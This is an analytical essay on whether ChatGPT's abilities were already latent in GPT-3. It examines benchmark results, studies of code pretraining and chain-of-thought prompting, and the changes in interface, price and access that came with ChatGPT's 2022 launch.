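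Neither the new base model nor any of the tuning made the models hard to distract. The researchers altered the test items to see whether the models' answers would hold up, for instance by adding a sentence to each MNLI item. With three examples, the five models tested on these longer items (all but davinci) scored between 37 and 44, not far above guessing. A score of 70 on the original items therefore overstates how well they could judge whether one statement follows from another.

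### Exam questions and school mathematics

Most of these datasets test fairly simple language skills. Published results on harder problems are less complete. Before *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM tested 30 models on the same set of scenarios.

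Most HELM prompts call for only the answer, which puts models at a disadvantage on multi-step problems. Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) collected scores for *Chain-of-Thought Hub* from prompts that mostly included worked examples with the reasoning written out. They chose few-shot prompts because both base and tuned models can use them. Scores from HELM and the Hub therefore can't be compared directly.

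Two of the Hub's tests are MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 64.5 | 66.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | No score |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 74.9 |

OpenAI's training after code-davinci-002 changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Supervised tuning lowered the score, and reinforcement learning restored it. On the HumanEval programming problems, code-davinci-002 scored 47.0 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 48.1.

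GSM8K fits the unlocking account less well, because gpt-3.5-turbo finished 8 points ahead of the base model. Tuning may have added some mathematical skill, but the gap may also come from different prompts, since the gpt-3.5-turbo score is from the Hub's own run and the other three models' scores are from earlier papers. Prompt differences may also explain the 11-point drop at text-davinci-002. The Hub has no scores for davinci, so it can't show how much of this ability existed in 2020.

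OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its next model, GPT-4. It said in the announcement that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that RLHF lowers exam results unless the developer works to prevent it.

### Why the age of the base model matters

Fu, Peng and Khot thought code-davinci-002 was a different model from the GPT-3 of 2020, not the same model with some extra tuning, and gave two reasons. If it had been the same model, ChatGPT's abilities could have been present but unused for two and a half years.

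One reason is the length of text the model could take in. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens, and code-davinci-002 could handle 8,192. GPT models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, so a model trained on 2,048 positions has no numbers for position 2,049 and does badly if it is simply given longer text. The other reason is the age of the data. GPT-3's web text came from 2016 to 2019, while code-davinci-002's training data extended into 2021.

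Neither point is decisive, because OpenAI could have continued pretraining the old GPT-3 on longer and newer documents, which would have given it both the extra positions and the later knowledge. The authors also suggested that GPT-3.5 came from a larger model than GPT-3, but they called this an educated guess.

Later evidence favours a new training run. In its GPT-4 announcement of March 2023, OpenAI said that it had rebuilt all its training software over the previous two years and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. It had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago" as a first test of the system, which agrees with the early 2022 date in its ChatGPT launch post. OpenAI didn't say explicitly that it had started from scratch, but it would be odd to test a new system for large training runs by just training an old model further.

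Even if OpenAI reused GPT-3's weights, the additional pretraining could have taught the model a great deal. Facts are the simplest example, because no prompt can get a model whose data stopped in 2019 to recount an event from 2021. The MNLI scores suggest that some skills were new as well.

Researchers can no longer settle the matter by testing the original davinci through the API, because OpenAI has replaced it with davinci-002. OpenAI gives the new base model's knowledge cutoff as September 2021, so its training data is newer than that of the 2020 GPT-3.

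The overhang in GPT-3.5 lasted months rather than years. From the spring of 2022, a developer could get 79% on QQP and 75% on MNLI from code-davinci-002 by putting three examples in the prompt. A year later, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 79% and 69% with no examples. On these two tests, the chat model gave its users about the same performance that developers could already get from the base model with a careful prompt. With the same three examples, the GPT-3 of 2020 came within 10 points of 79% on QQP but did no better than guessing on MNLI.

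## Training on code as a possible source of step-by-step reasoning

Fu, Peng and Khot suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned multi-step reasoning from the large amount of code in its pretraining data. If so, the original 2020 GPT-3 didn't have this ability, and later tuning didn't create it.

They used "reasoning" mainly to mean using a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model might be asked how much change a shopper gets from £20 after buying three books at £4 each. With a chain of thought, it first writes that the books cost £12, then subtracts to get £8.

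The argument that tuning used too little data to add much ability doesn't apply to code. OpenAI trained the first Codex on 159 gigabytes of code, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's training data, which is enough to teach a model something new.

### What the 2022 models showed

The table lists the main cases Fu, Peng and Khot relied on. They gave two different figures for the share of code in the training data of PaLM, a 2022 Google model.

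| Model | Code in training | Use of a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | None | None |
| text-davinci-001 | Presumably none | Weak |
| code-cushman-001 (an early Codex) | Further training on code | Sometimes better than text-davinci-001 |
| PaLM | 5% or 8% | Yes |
| code-davinci-002 | Text and code, amounts unpublished | Strong |

The best evidence in the table comes from code-cushman-001. It had only 12 billion parameters but sometimes reasoned better than text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had built on a far larger GPT-3, so size can't explain the difference.

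The other comparisons are weaker. PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3, and code-davinci-002 had newer training data and could take in longer text. The case of text-davinci-001 also became less clear-cut after Denny Zhou of Google Brain sent a correction. The authors had written that it could not use a chain of thought, and they changed this to say that it could but did much worse. If a model can reason a little without training on code, code may have strengthened the ability rather than created it.

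Fu, Peng and Khot warned that all of this was correlation and that there was "no hard evidence" that training on code caused step-by-step reasoning. They called this idea "a hypothesis we tend to believe", and used stronger wording for the claim that tuning only unlocks ability.

### Models trained with and without code

A better test is to train models that differ only in how much code is in their training data. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a mainly Chinese-language model of 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of text and about 50 of Python code, then compared it with an existing model of the same size trained on text alone. The model trained with code scored 36.1% instead of 32.2% on analogies and 28.7% instead of 27.0% on legal questions, with almost no difference on science questions. It also scored 40.9% instead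 of 36.4% on a logic test, but the published scores are consistent with a test of only 22 questions, which would make the gain a single question. On a reading comprehension test, it scored 8.7 instead of 15.3.

The same researchers also put a ready-made chain of thought in the prompt. The code model still scored higher, but the reasoning helped both models about equally. It added 24 points to the code model's science score and 23 to the text model's, and about 37 points to each model's score on analogies. This experiment tests whether a model can use reasoning written by someone else, which is easier than producing its own.

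Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, pointed out that the comparison wasn't well controlled. The model trained with code had seen about 42 billion tokens and the text model about 26.5 billion, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. The two models also differed slightly in design and training settings.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters on the same amount of data, 200 billion tokens each, and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. The average score on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language was highest at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with no code. That is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would rise by less than 2 points. With only code, the reasoning score fell by 18.3%. Recall of facts got worse as the share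 of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

Changing the order of the training data produced a larger gain. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on the same amount of text alone. However, the tests were question answering, sentence completion and similar tasks, few of which need a written series of steps, so the results are only indirect evidence about chains of thought.

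Petty and colleagues varied the share of code in the training data of models with 374 million parameters, training each version five times from different random starting points. In one set of models, code replaced text. In another, they kept all the text and added code, up to half of the total. In both sets, the models got better at multi-digit arithmetic and at turning sentences into logical notation as the share of code rose. On the harder part of one notation test, a line fitted to the results rises by about 15 points between no code and all code.

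More code also made the models worse at general knowledge, at turning active sentences into passive ones, and at a test of reasoning about imaginary situations. Replacing text with code improved the best results across the multiple-choice tasks in a large public collection and widened the spread of results, but it did not significantly change the average. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that code improves reasoning in general.

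All these models are far smaller than GPT-3.5, and the effect of a data mixture can change with model size. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. At 240 million parameters, a mixture that raised scores on one benchmark often lowered them on similar benchmarks, but at 1 billion, scores on similar benchmarks tended to rise together.

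### The largest test, from 2026

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They separated bare programs, with comments and explanations removed, from documents that mix code with ordinary language. They then trained models with and without the bare programs. Both training sets included the mixed documents, and the set without bare programs had more of all the other data to replace them.

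Bare code improved programming, as expected, but models trained on it scored 14.4% lower on average in mathematics and about 2% lower on two tests of common sense. Bare code made almost no difference on GSM8K, the school maths test on which code-davinci-002 had stood out in 2022.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and used it to find mathematical writing laid out like code, with explicit steps and indentation. They replaced some of the ordinary mathematical text with this writing, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. The table shows the change in score from each experiment. GSM8K and CMath contain the easier problems.

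| Test | Adding bare code | Using more structured maths text |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath | −3% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that models learn to reason from text that sets out reasoning step by step, and that earlier studies had attributed to code an effect that came from the explanations mixed in with it. Some results from Aryabumi and colleagues fit this conclusion. When they replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with notebooks, discussions of software problems, and questions and answers, its reasoning score rose by 6.3%.

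The losses in the middle column are weaker evidence against the 2022 hypothesis than they appear, because the model without code was trained on more mathematics instead. GPT-3's data came from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and adding code to that could have helped even if it doesn't help a model already trained on plenty of worked mathematics. OpenAI also hasn't published how much of the code in GPT-3.5's training data came with explanations. But the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that programs alone teach a model to reason.

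### How code might help

There are three main proposals for how code could teach reasoning, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

One possible explanation is that code trains a model to connect distant parts of a text. Peter Liu of Google Brain suggested to Fu, Peng and Khot that the next word in ordinary language usually depends on the words just before it, whereas programmers have to close brackets opened much earlier or refer to functions defined far away. Ma and colleagues made a similar suggestion after examining sample programs, but did not test it. Petty and colleagues came closest to testing it by checking whether their models balanced the brackets in logical notation. Training on more code barely changed how often the brackets balanced, even where it made the answers more accurate. However, the outputs were short, so the effect of distance remains largely untested.

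Another proposal is that code teaches a model to work through a problem in order, because programs are explicit procedures. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this in 3,331 experiments by altering code before using it to tune models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Damaging the code's layout and structure generally did more harm than changing variable names or comments, especially for maths and programming. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, so the exact syntax isn't essential. But numbered steps in ordinary language generally did worst, which is odd if the benefit comes from the procedure itself.

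Two experiments used abstract data instead of code. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model first trained on data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Given 32 attempts at each GSM8K problem, it solved 37.9% at least once, compared with 36.6% without the early training. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) trained small models on abstract data generated by algorithms for as little as the first 1% of pretraining. This raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require following a chain of facts, but did not consistently help with comparing or combining separate facts. Training on rules and sequences can therefore help even without code, but the gains are small.

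The third proposal is that code teaches a model to keep track of changing state. A program may change a variable many times, and predicting the program's output requires knowing the variable's current value. The same skill would help a reader work out which box holds a key that has been moved several times. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared base models with versions that had received further training on code. The versions trained on a lot of extra code were better at tracking things described in ordinary language. More data alone probably isn't the explanation, because extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. Tuning the models to be more useful to people didn't consistently help either. State tracking therefore has the most direct support of the three proposals.

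### Whether the code has to come early

If adding a little code after pretraining produced the same reasoning, the ability could have been latent in the earlier model. Ma and colleagues found mixed results when they added code during instruction tuning. Their 2.6-billion-parameter text model scored higher on the logic and legal tests but lower on science questions and analogies.

Training on a small amount of code can change how more recent models perform. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, tuned six models that already followed instructions on 1,706 programming examples. Average question-answering scores rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points on all six. Maths scores improved on four models and programming scores on three, but one model lost 3.0 points in maths and another lost 6.5 in programming. Because there were so few examples, the tuning probably brought out skills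 the models already had. But developers now routinely include code in pretraining, so the study doesn't show that the same tuning would have worked on the GPT-3 of 2020.

Shinnick and Saratchandran's result suggests otherwise. Their abstract data helped when it came before ordinary text, helped much less when they mixed the two, and did nothing when it came after pretraining. The early advantage lasted through billions of tokens of later training. At least in small models, then, some data has an effect early in training that it can't produce later.

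### What this means for GPT-3

An ability that depends on new pretraining data was not latent in a model trained without that data. If code gave GPT-3.5 its multi-step reasoning, the overhang for that ability began in early 2022, not 2020, because OpenAI finished the new base model in early 2022.

The evidence for this limit is fairly weak if it rests on code alone. The gains in controlled experiments are mostly a few percent and come from small models. In the newest large experiment, the gains were attributed to explained steps rather than bare programs. None of these experiments found a gain close to the 41-point gap between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 on MNLI.

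That gap is better evidence that the GPT-3 of 2020 lacked something, which could have been code, worked explanations, newer text or more training. The corrected account of text-davinci-001 suggests that GPT-3 had some ability to produce chains of thought, and that tuning it on code-free data had not brought out much. A firmer answer would have needed a serious attempt to get step-by-step solutions from the original davinci, with good worked examples and many tries at each problem.

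## A one-line prompt that raised reasoning scores in 2022

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found that large models solve many more word problems when the examples in the prompt include written-out working (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for most of their arithmetic tests. In May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found that most of the gain was available without any examples (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question raised text-davinci-002's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, with no change to the model's weights.

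They also tried the sentence on the original davinci, the GPT-3 of 2020. The experiments on code had included no serious attempt to get step-by-step solutions out of that model, and their study is the closest thing to one.

### Two prompts for each question

The method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step", which the model continues. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's continuation, then ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The researchers took the first number in the reply as the answer. They used the second call only because a computer can mark a number much more easily than a paragraph.

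In one problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and the question is how long they will last if she eats 8 a day. When prompted to give a number immediately, text-davinci-002 answered three days. With the added sentence, it wrote that she had 16 pieces, enough for two days at 8 a day, and gave the correct answer, 2.

The baseline prompt did not ask for steps and ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which pushes the model to produce a number immediately. A customer who simply typed the question might have received some working anyway, but Kojima and colleagues did not measure how often. The 61-point gain on MultiArith is therefore the difference between answering with working and answering without it, and the gain over a plainly typed question may have been smaller.

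The wording of the answer prompt made little difference in arithmetic. With a bare "The answer is", the model scored 22.7% on MultiArith without steps and 79.3% with them. The wording mattered much more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several inferences. With the bare wording, the model scored 54.3% without any steps, about the same as the 54.8% it scored with steps under the other wording. The apparent gain from the steps came from comparing that 54.8% with the 12.7% the model scored without steps under the same wording. That lower score is far below guessing, which suggests that the model was mostly replying with something other than yes or no.

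Other prompts give a sense of how much the sentence was worth. All these scores are for text-davinci-002.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, immediate answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding five words to the prompt improved the score about four-fifths as much as adding eight worked solutions. A tester who used only ordinary few-shot prompts, which give answers without working, would have concluded that the model could solve about one GSM8K problem in six.

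The gain depended on the wording. The researchers tried 16 openings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Picking the best of 16 on the test itself inflates the top score a little, but the effect can't be large, since "First," came within two points of it.

### What the written steps do

These models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3) to produce each token. If the answer has to be the next token, the model must do all the arithmetic in one pass. If it writes "16 pieces" first, those words become part of the input, and the next pass can start from 16 instead of from 11 and 5.

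*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many calculations it can do one after another. Writing T steps raises that number to T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each written token as a kind of memory that the model reads back. For an input of length n, it shows that a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, while a number proportional to n lets the model solve more sequential problems. According to a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. With a chain of unlimited length, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical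 model of a computer.

These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. The problem about Megan's candy takes one addition and one division, and 96 layers should be enough for both. For school arithmetic, a more likely explanation is that the model had learned to solve such problems a line at a time, because people write out solutions that way, and had learned much less about solving them in a single pass.

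Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could raise scores. They had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before giving the answer. Scores were about the same as with no dots. The dots give the model additional passes, but they don't carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next. Asking for the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit of the steps didn't come only from calling up relevant knowledge.

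The phrase may work more like a label than an instruction. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained open model, Olmo-3-7B, and replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout its next 10 billion tokens of training data. They tested the resulting model on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. With the prompt "Think duck duck goose", it scored 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the unedited data. With "Think step by step", it scored 15%. So a phrase can bring out worked solutions because it appeared near them in training, regardless of its meaning. Olmo's data includes many machine-written reasoning traces that repeatedly pair the same few openings with long solutions, so the association is probably stronger than in the models of 2022.

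### Where the prompt failed

The next table gives MultiArith scores for five of the 17 models Kojima and colleagues tested. OpenAI did not publish the size of text-curie-001, but judging by its name, it is probably the same size as curie.

| Model | Immediate answer | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie (GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
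| text-curie-001 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| davinci (GPT-3, 175 billion) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The sentence did not help small models. GPT-2, from 2019, responded to a problem about cupcakes by repeating that Todd eats 32 of them until it reached its output limit. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, numbered its steps from 1 to 25 but left them blank. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar with worked examples. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and the gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

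Several of the models that failed were both old and small, but size seems to have mattered more than age. OPT, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2022, fell from 3.7% to 2.2%, while davinci, from 2020, improved nearly sixfold.

The sentence also didn't help on questions that don't need several steps. It made little difference on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house", but the expected answer was "child's room". In arithmetic too, the model sometimes reached the right answer and kept going. It correctly calculated that seven adult meals at $5 come to $35, then added the eight children, who ate free, and answered 43.

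*To CoT or not to CoT?* later found the same pattern on a much larger scale, combining results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models. Writing out steps brought large benefits mainly in maths and logic. On the MMLU exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

The one-line prompt raised text-davinci-002's scores on logic puzzles. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of four names rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. On puzzles where three people swapped objects and the model had to say who ended up with what, accuracy rose from 31.3%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4%.

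### Ability nobody had asked for and ability that was absent

Text-davinci-002 could already solve most MultiArith problems, but the usual prompts didn't get it to. "Let's think step by step" contains no facts about the problems and no method for solving them, so the working came from the model. The right answers were rarely luck, since the working was sound in 47 of a random sample of 50.

As far as prompting can show, the two curie models lacked the ability. Both scored below 7% even with eight worked solutions, which are much more help than one sentence. A low score on a plain question can't distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that needs a better prompt to show it. On plain questions, davinci scored 3.3% and text-curie-001 scored 4.3%, and their scores diverged only when both got more help.

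Further training can give a small model some of the reasoning ability it lacks. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, trained models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on worked explanations, and their average scores on a set of hard tasks rose by 4.3 and 2.6 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a chain of thought has been helping smaller and smaller models, partly because developers now tune models for it. These findings don't show that the small models of 2022 could already reason in steps, because the training may have taught them to.

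Davinci, the GPT-3 of 2020, falls between the two cases. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, it solved 44.3% of the MultiArith problems, although its training data contained almost no code. It therefore had a fair amount of latent ability in multi-step arithmetic, more than Fu, Peng and Khot's account would suggest. Tuning made that ability easier to reach. Text-davinci-001, built on the same base model, scored 47.8% with the single sentence, about as much as davinci scored with the eight solutions. But with those eight solutions, text-davinci-001 scored 36.8% and text-davinci-002 scored 93.0%. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so much of the newer model's skill probably came from its new base model.

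*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) gives further evidence that large models have this ability before anyone asks for it. Models usually generate text by greedy decoding, choosing the most likely token each time. The researchers made Google's PaLM 2 start with a lower-ranked token, such as its second or third choice, and then continue greedily. In many cases it wrote out a worked solution without being told to.

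The one-line prompt is the strongest direct evidence of latent capability from before ChatGPT, because the same model was tested with and without it and nothing else changed. InstructGPT's training, by contrast, changed the weights, and comparisons between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 involve different base models. Text-davinci-002 was new when Kojima and colleagues tested it in April and May 2022, but OpenAI had been selling access to davinci since 2020, and that model's ability had gone largely unnoticed. The researchers Reynolds and McDonell had used a similar phrase on a simple arithmetic problem in 2021, but they did not measure its effect across different tasks.

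OpenAI hadn't published what it trained text-davinci-002 on, so the tuning could have included worked solutions. That would not explain why the sentence also worked on davinci, or on Google's PaLM, whose GSM8K score rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. When the researchers sampled 40 solutions from PaLM for each problem and took the most common answer, it reached 70.1%, which nearly doubled the gap that the sentence had revealed. This was a usable method because choosing the most common answer doesn't require knowing the right one.

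These results all concern arithmetic and small puzzles. InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted ideas or a piece of writing, which a chain of thought probably wouldn't have improved much. The study didn't cover what users wanted or how they reacted, so we can't infer from the gap it found why the public responded to ChatGPT as it did.

### How later models absorbed the phrase

Developers have since trained their models on many worked solutions, and many models now write out steps unprompted. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K test on three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral specialises in maths, while the other two are general assistants. The last column gives each model's best result with worked examples from the GSM8K training set.

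| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The sentence raised text-davinci-002's score on this test by 30 points. It raised Mathstral's and Qwen's scores by about 2 points, and worked examples, the best prompt of 2022, now lowered them. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the examples' layout distracts a model that already has its own. Llama, which was less likely to start with the working, still gained 14 points from the sentence.

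The gain shrank partly because the baseline was fairer, since these models could write what they liked when given only the question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, included a baseline closer to the one from 2022. They gave eight models 198 very hard science questions, 25 times each, and told them either to answer directly or to think step by step. Asking for steps raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. It added about 3% for o3-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before replying, and subtracted 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made these three models take 20% to 80% longer to reply.

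Many of the ordinary models wrote a short chain of thought when given no instruction about whether to do so. Preventing this could still lower their scores, much as it had for text-davinci-002.

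## The release of ChatGPT: what changed in interface, price and access

On 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT came out, anyone with an OpenAI account in a supported country could already use the Playground, a web page, to ask questions of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, without programming. OpenAI had ended the waiting list for its API a year earlier, when it reported that tens of thousands of developers were using its models (OpenAI, 2021). ChatGPT was easier to use and free. According to the product reading, these changes were enough to explain what followed.

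### The day before and the day after

OpenAI had designed the Playground for developers. The blog Why Try AI told readers to open the beta site, sign up and choose text-davinci-003 in a column of settings. To hold a conversation, a user had to keep the whole exchange in the text box and resend it with each new message.

This affected the price. Techzine's *OpenAI releases new GPT-3 generative text model* reported a price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. OpenAI's *Pricing*, as archived in January 2023, shows that the company charged for both the text a user sent and the text the model returned, and that the Playground cost the same as the API. Suppose each question and its answer add 200 tokens. The first exchange costs 0.4 cents, but the tenth costs 4 cents because the user has to send the previous nine again, and the ten exchanges together cost 22 cents. New users got $18 of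 credit, valid for three months, which was enough for about 80 such conversations. The price can't have stopped many people from trying the model, though the prospect of a bill may have put some off.

On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a link to ChatGPT. People still needed an account, but ChatGPT was free during what OpenAI called a research preview and had no settings to adjust. The page kept track of the conversation, so a user could ask for a poem and then type "make it shorter".

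OpenAI bore the computing cost of ChatGPT, which Altman put at "single-digit cents" per interaction, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). According to documents Kahn had seen, OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million and its projected net loss was $544.5 million. Another company offering the same service free would have had to pay OpenAI's list price. At 22 cents per conversation, it would have paid $220,000 for one conversation with each of a million people.

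### A million users in five days

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days of its release. Most OpenAI employees who answered an internal poll had expected between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). When somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes a different account, in which employees bet on the number of users in the first week and the highest guess was 100,000.

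GPT-3 had taken about two years to reach a million sign-ups (Thompson, 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*). Comparing this with ChatGPT's growth exaggerates the difference in demand, since OpenAI kept a waiting list for most of those two years. But access alone doesn't explain ChatGPT's success, because by mid-2022 about a million people had signed up for a service that included the Playground, and the general public had barely noticed.

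The figures for the following weeks are less certain. *Reuters* reported an estimate, made outside OpenAI, of 100 million monthly users after two months, which *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?* (2025) repeats. The Verge puts the number at more than 30 million for the same date, though the two reports may not have counted users in the same way. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times what most of the staff had guessed.

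### What the people who built it said

Six weeks after the launch, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for about ten months. He had long believed that people would want to use these models through dialogue and had expected someone else to build a chat product. He also said in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) that progress from GPT-3 to ChatGPT was incremental and should have been predictable, and he wondered why he had been "miscalibrated" about the public's surprise.

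His colleagues gave similar accounts to *MIT Technology Review* in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). John Schulman, a co-founder who led the team that developed ChatGPT, said that its scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman later told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than models of similar quality.

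Ten months before ChatGPT launched, the default model on the API was InstructGPT, which was built on GPT-3. The first GPT-3.5 models reached developers only in the spring, roughly six to eight months before ChatGPT, so the statements are accurate only about the months just before the launch.

Altman's phrase "the model for ChatGPT" is also imprecise. Developers had models from the same family, but OpenAI didn't put the version it had tuned for conversation on the API until March 2023, so a developer who built a chat page in the summer of 2022 would have had to use a model without that tuning. Liam Fedus, a researcher who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a little, and that the data turned out to have "a big positive impact".

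Schulman told Manke that ChatGPT's ability was a second reason for its popularity. He thought it was "maybe slightly above threshold" in how seldom it made things up, and a little more aware of its own limits. Before the launch, OpenAI had also found it a bit more factual than other models, in tests that Schulman described to Heaven as limited.

A small improvement can matter a lot if people give up on a tool after its first obvious mistake. If a model gets 20% of answers wrong, about 11% of users will get through ten questions without seeing an error. At an error rate of 15%, about 20% will, so a five-point improvement on a test nearly doubles the number of satisfied users. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happened with ChatGPT. It made many mistakes at launch, and Fedus told The Verge that it "couldn't even do arithmetic".

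The chat interface and the extra training are also hard to separate historically, because they came out of the same project. According to Kahn, OpenAI first thought of the interface as a way to improve its models, since a conversation gives constant feedback that reinforcement learning can use.

The belief that ChatGPT added little ability affected how OpenAI judged its safety. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team had not considered it a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. But much the same model can do more harm when tens of millions of people use it, and Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had since turned problems the company already knew about into critical ones.

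### OpenAI's earlier limits on chatbots

Altman told the StrictlyVC audience that OpenAI had kept trying to persuade people to build a chat product and that "people wouldn't quite do it". But for much of that time, OpenAI's own rules were an obstacle to building one.

An undated answer on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, says developers may not use the API for open-ended conversational AI. It gives the risks as people becoming attached to the chatbot or misusing it, and conversations straying into matters such as medical or legal advice. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that new rules had prohibited an application halfway through its development. A reply, apparently from OpenAI, explained that the guidelines limited chatbots to a clear business or user-value purpose.

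The restrictions had a basis. One developer in that thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 without turning on OpenAI's content filter. The chatbot gave very good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when asked whether it was racist to use certain racist words, it said no each time. The developer who started the thread objected that a character in a game could hardly mislead anyone about anything important, and suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity.

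OpenAI also had to approve each application before the public could use it. In its old review form, OpenAI promised an approval, a refusal or a request for more information within about two working days. On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). ChatGPT came out three weeks later. The changelog gives no date for the end of the ban on open-ended chatbots.

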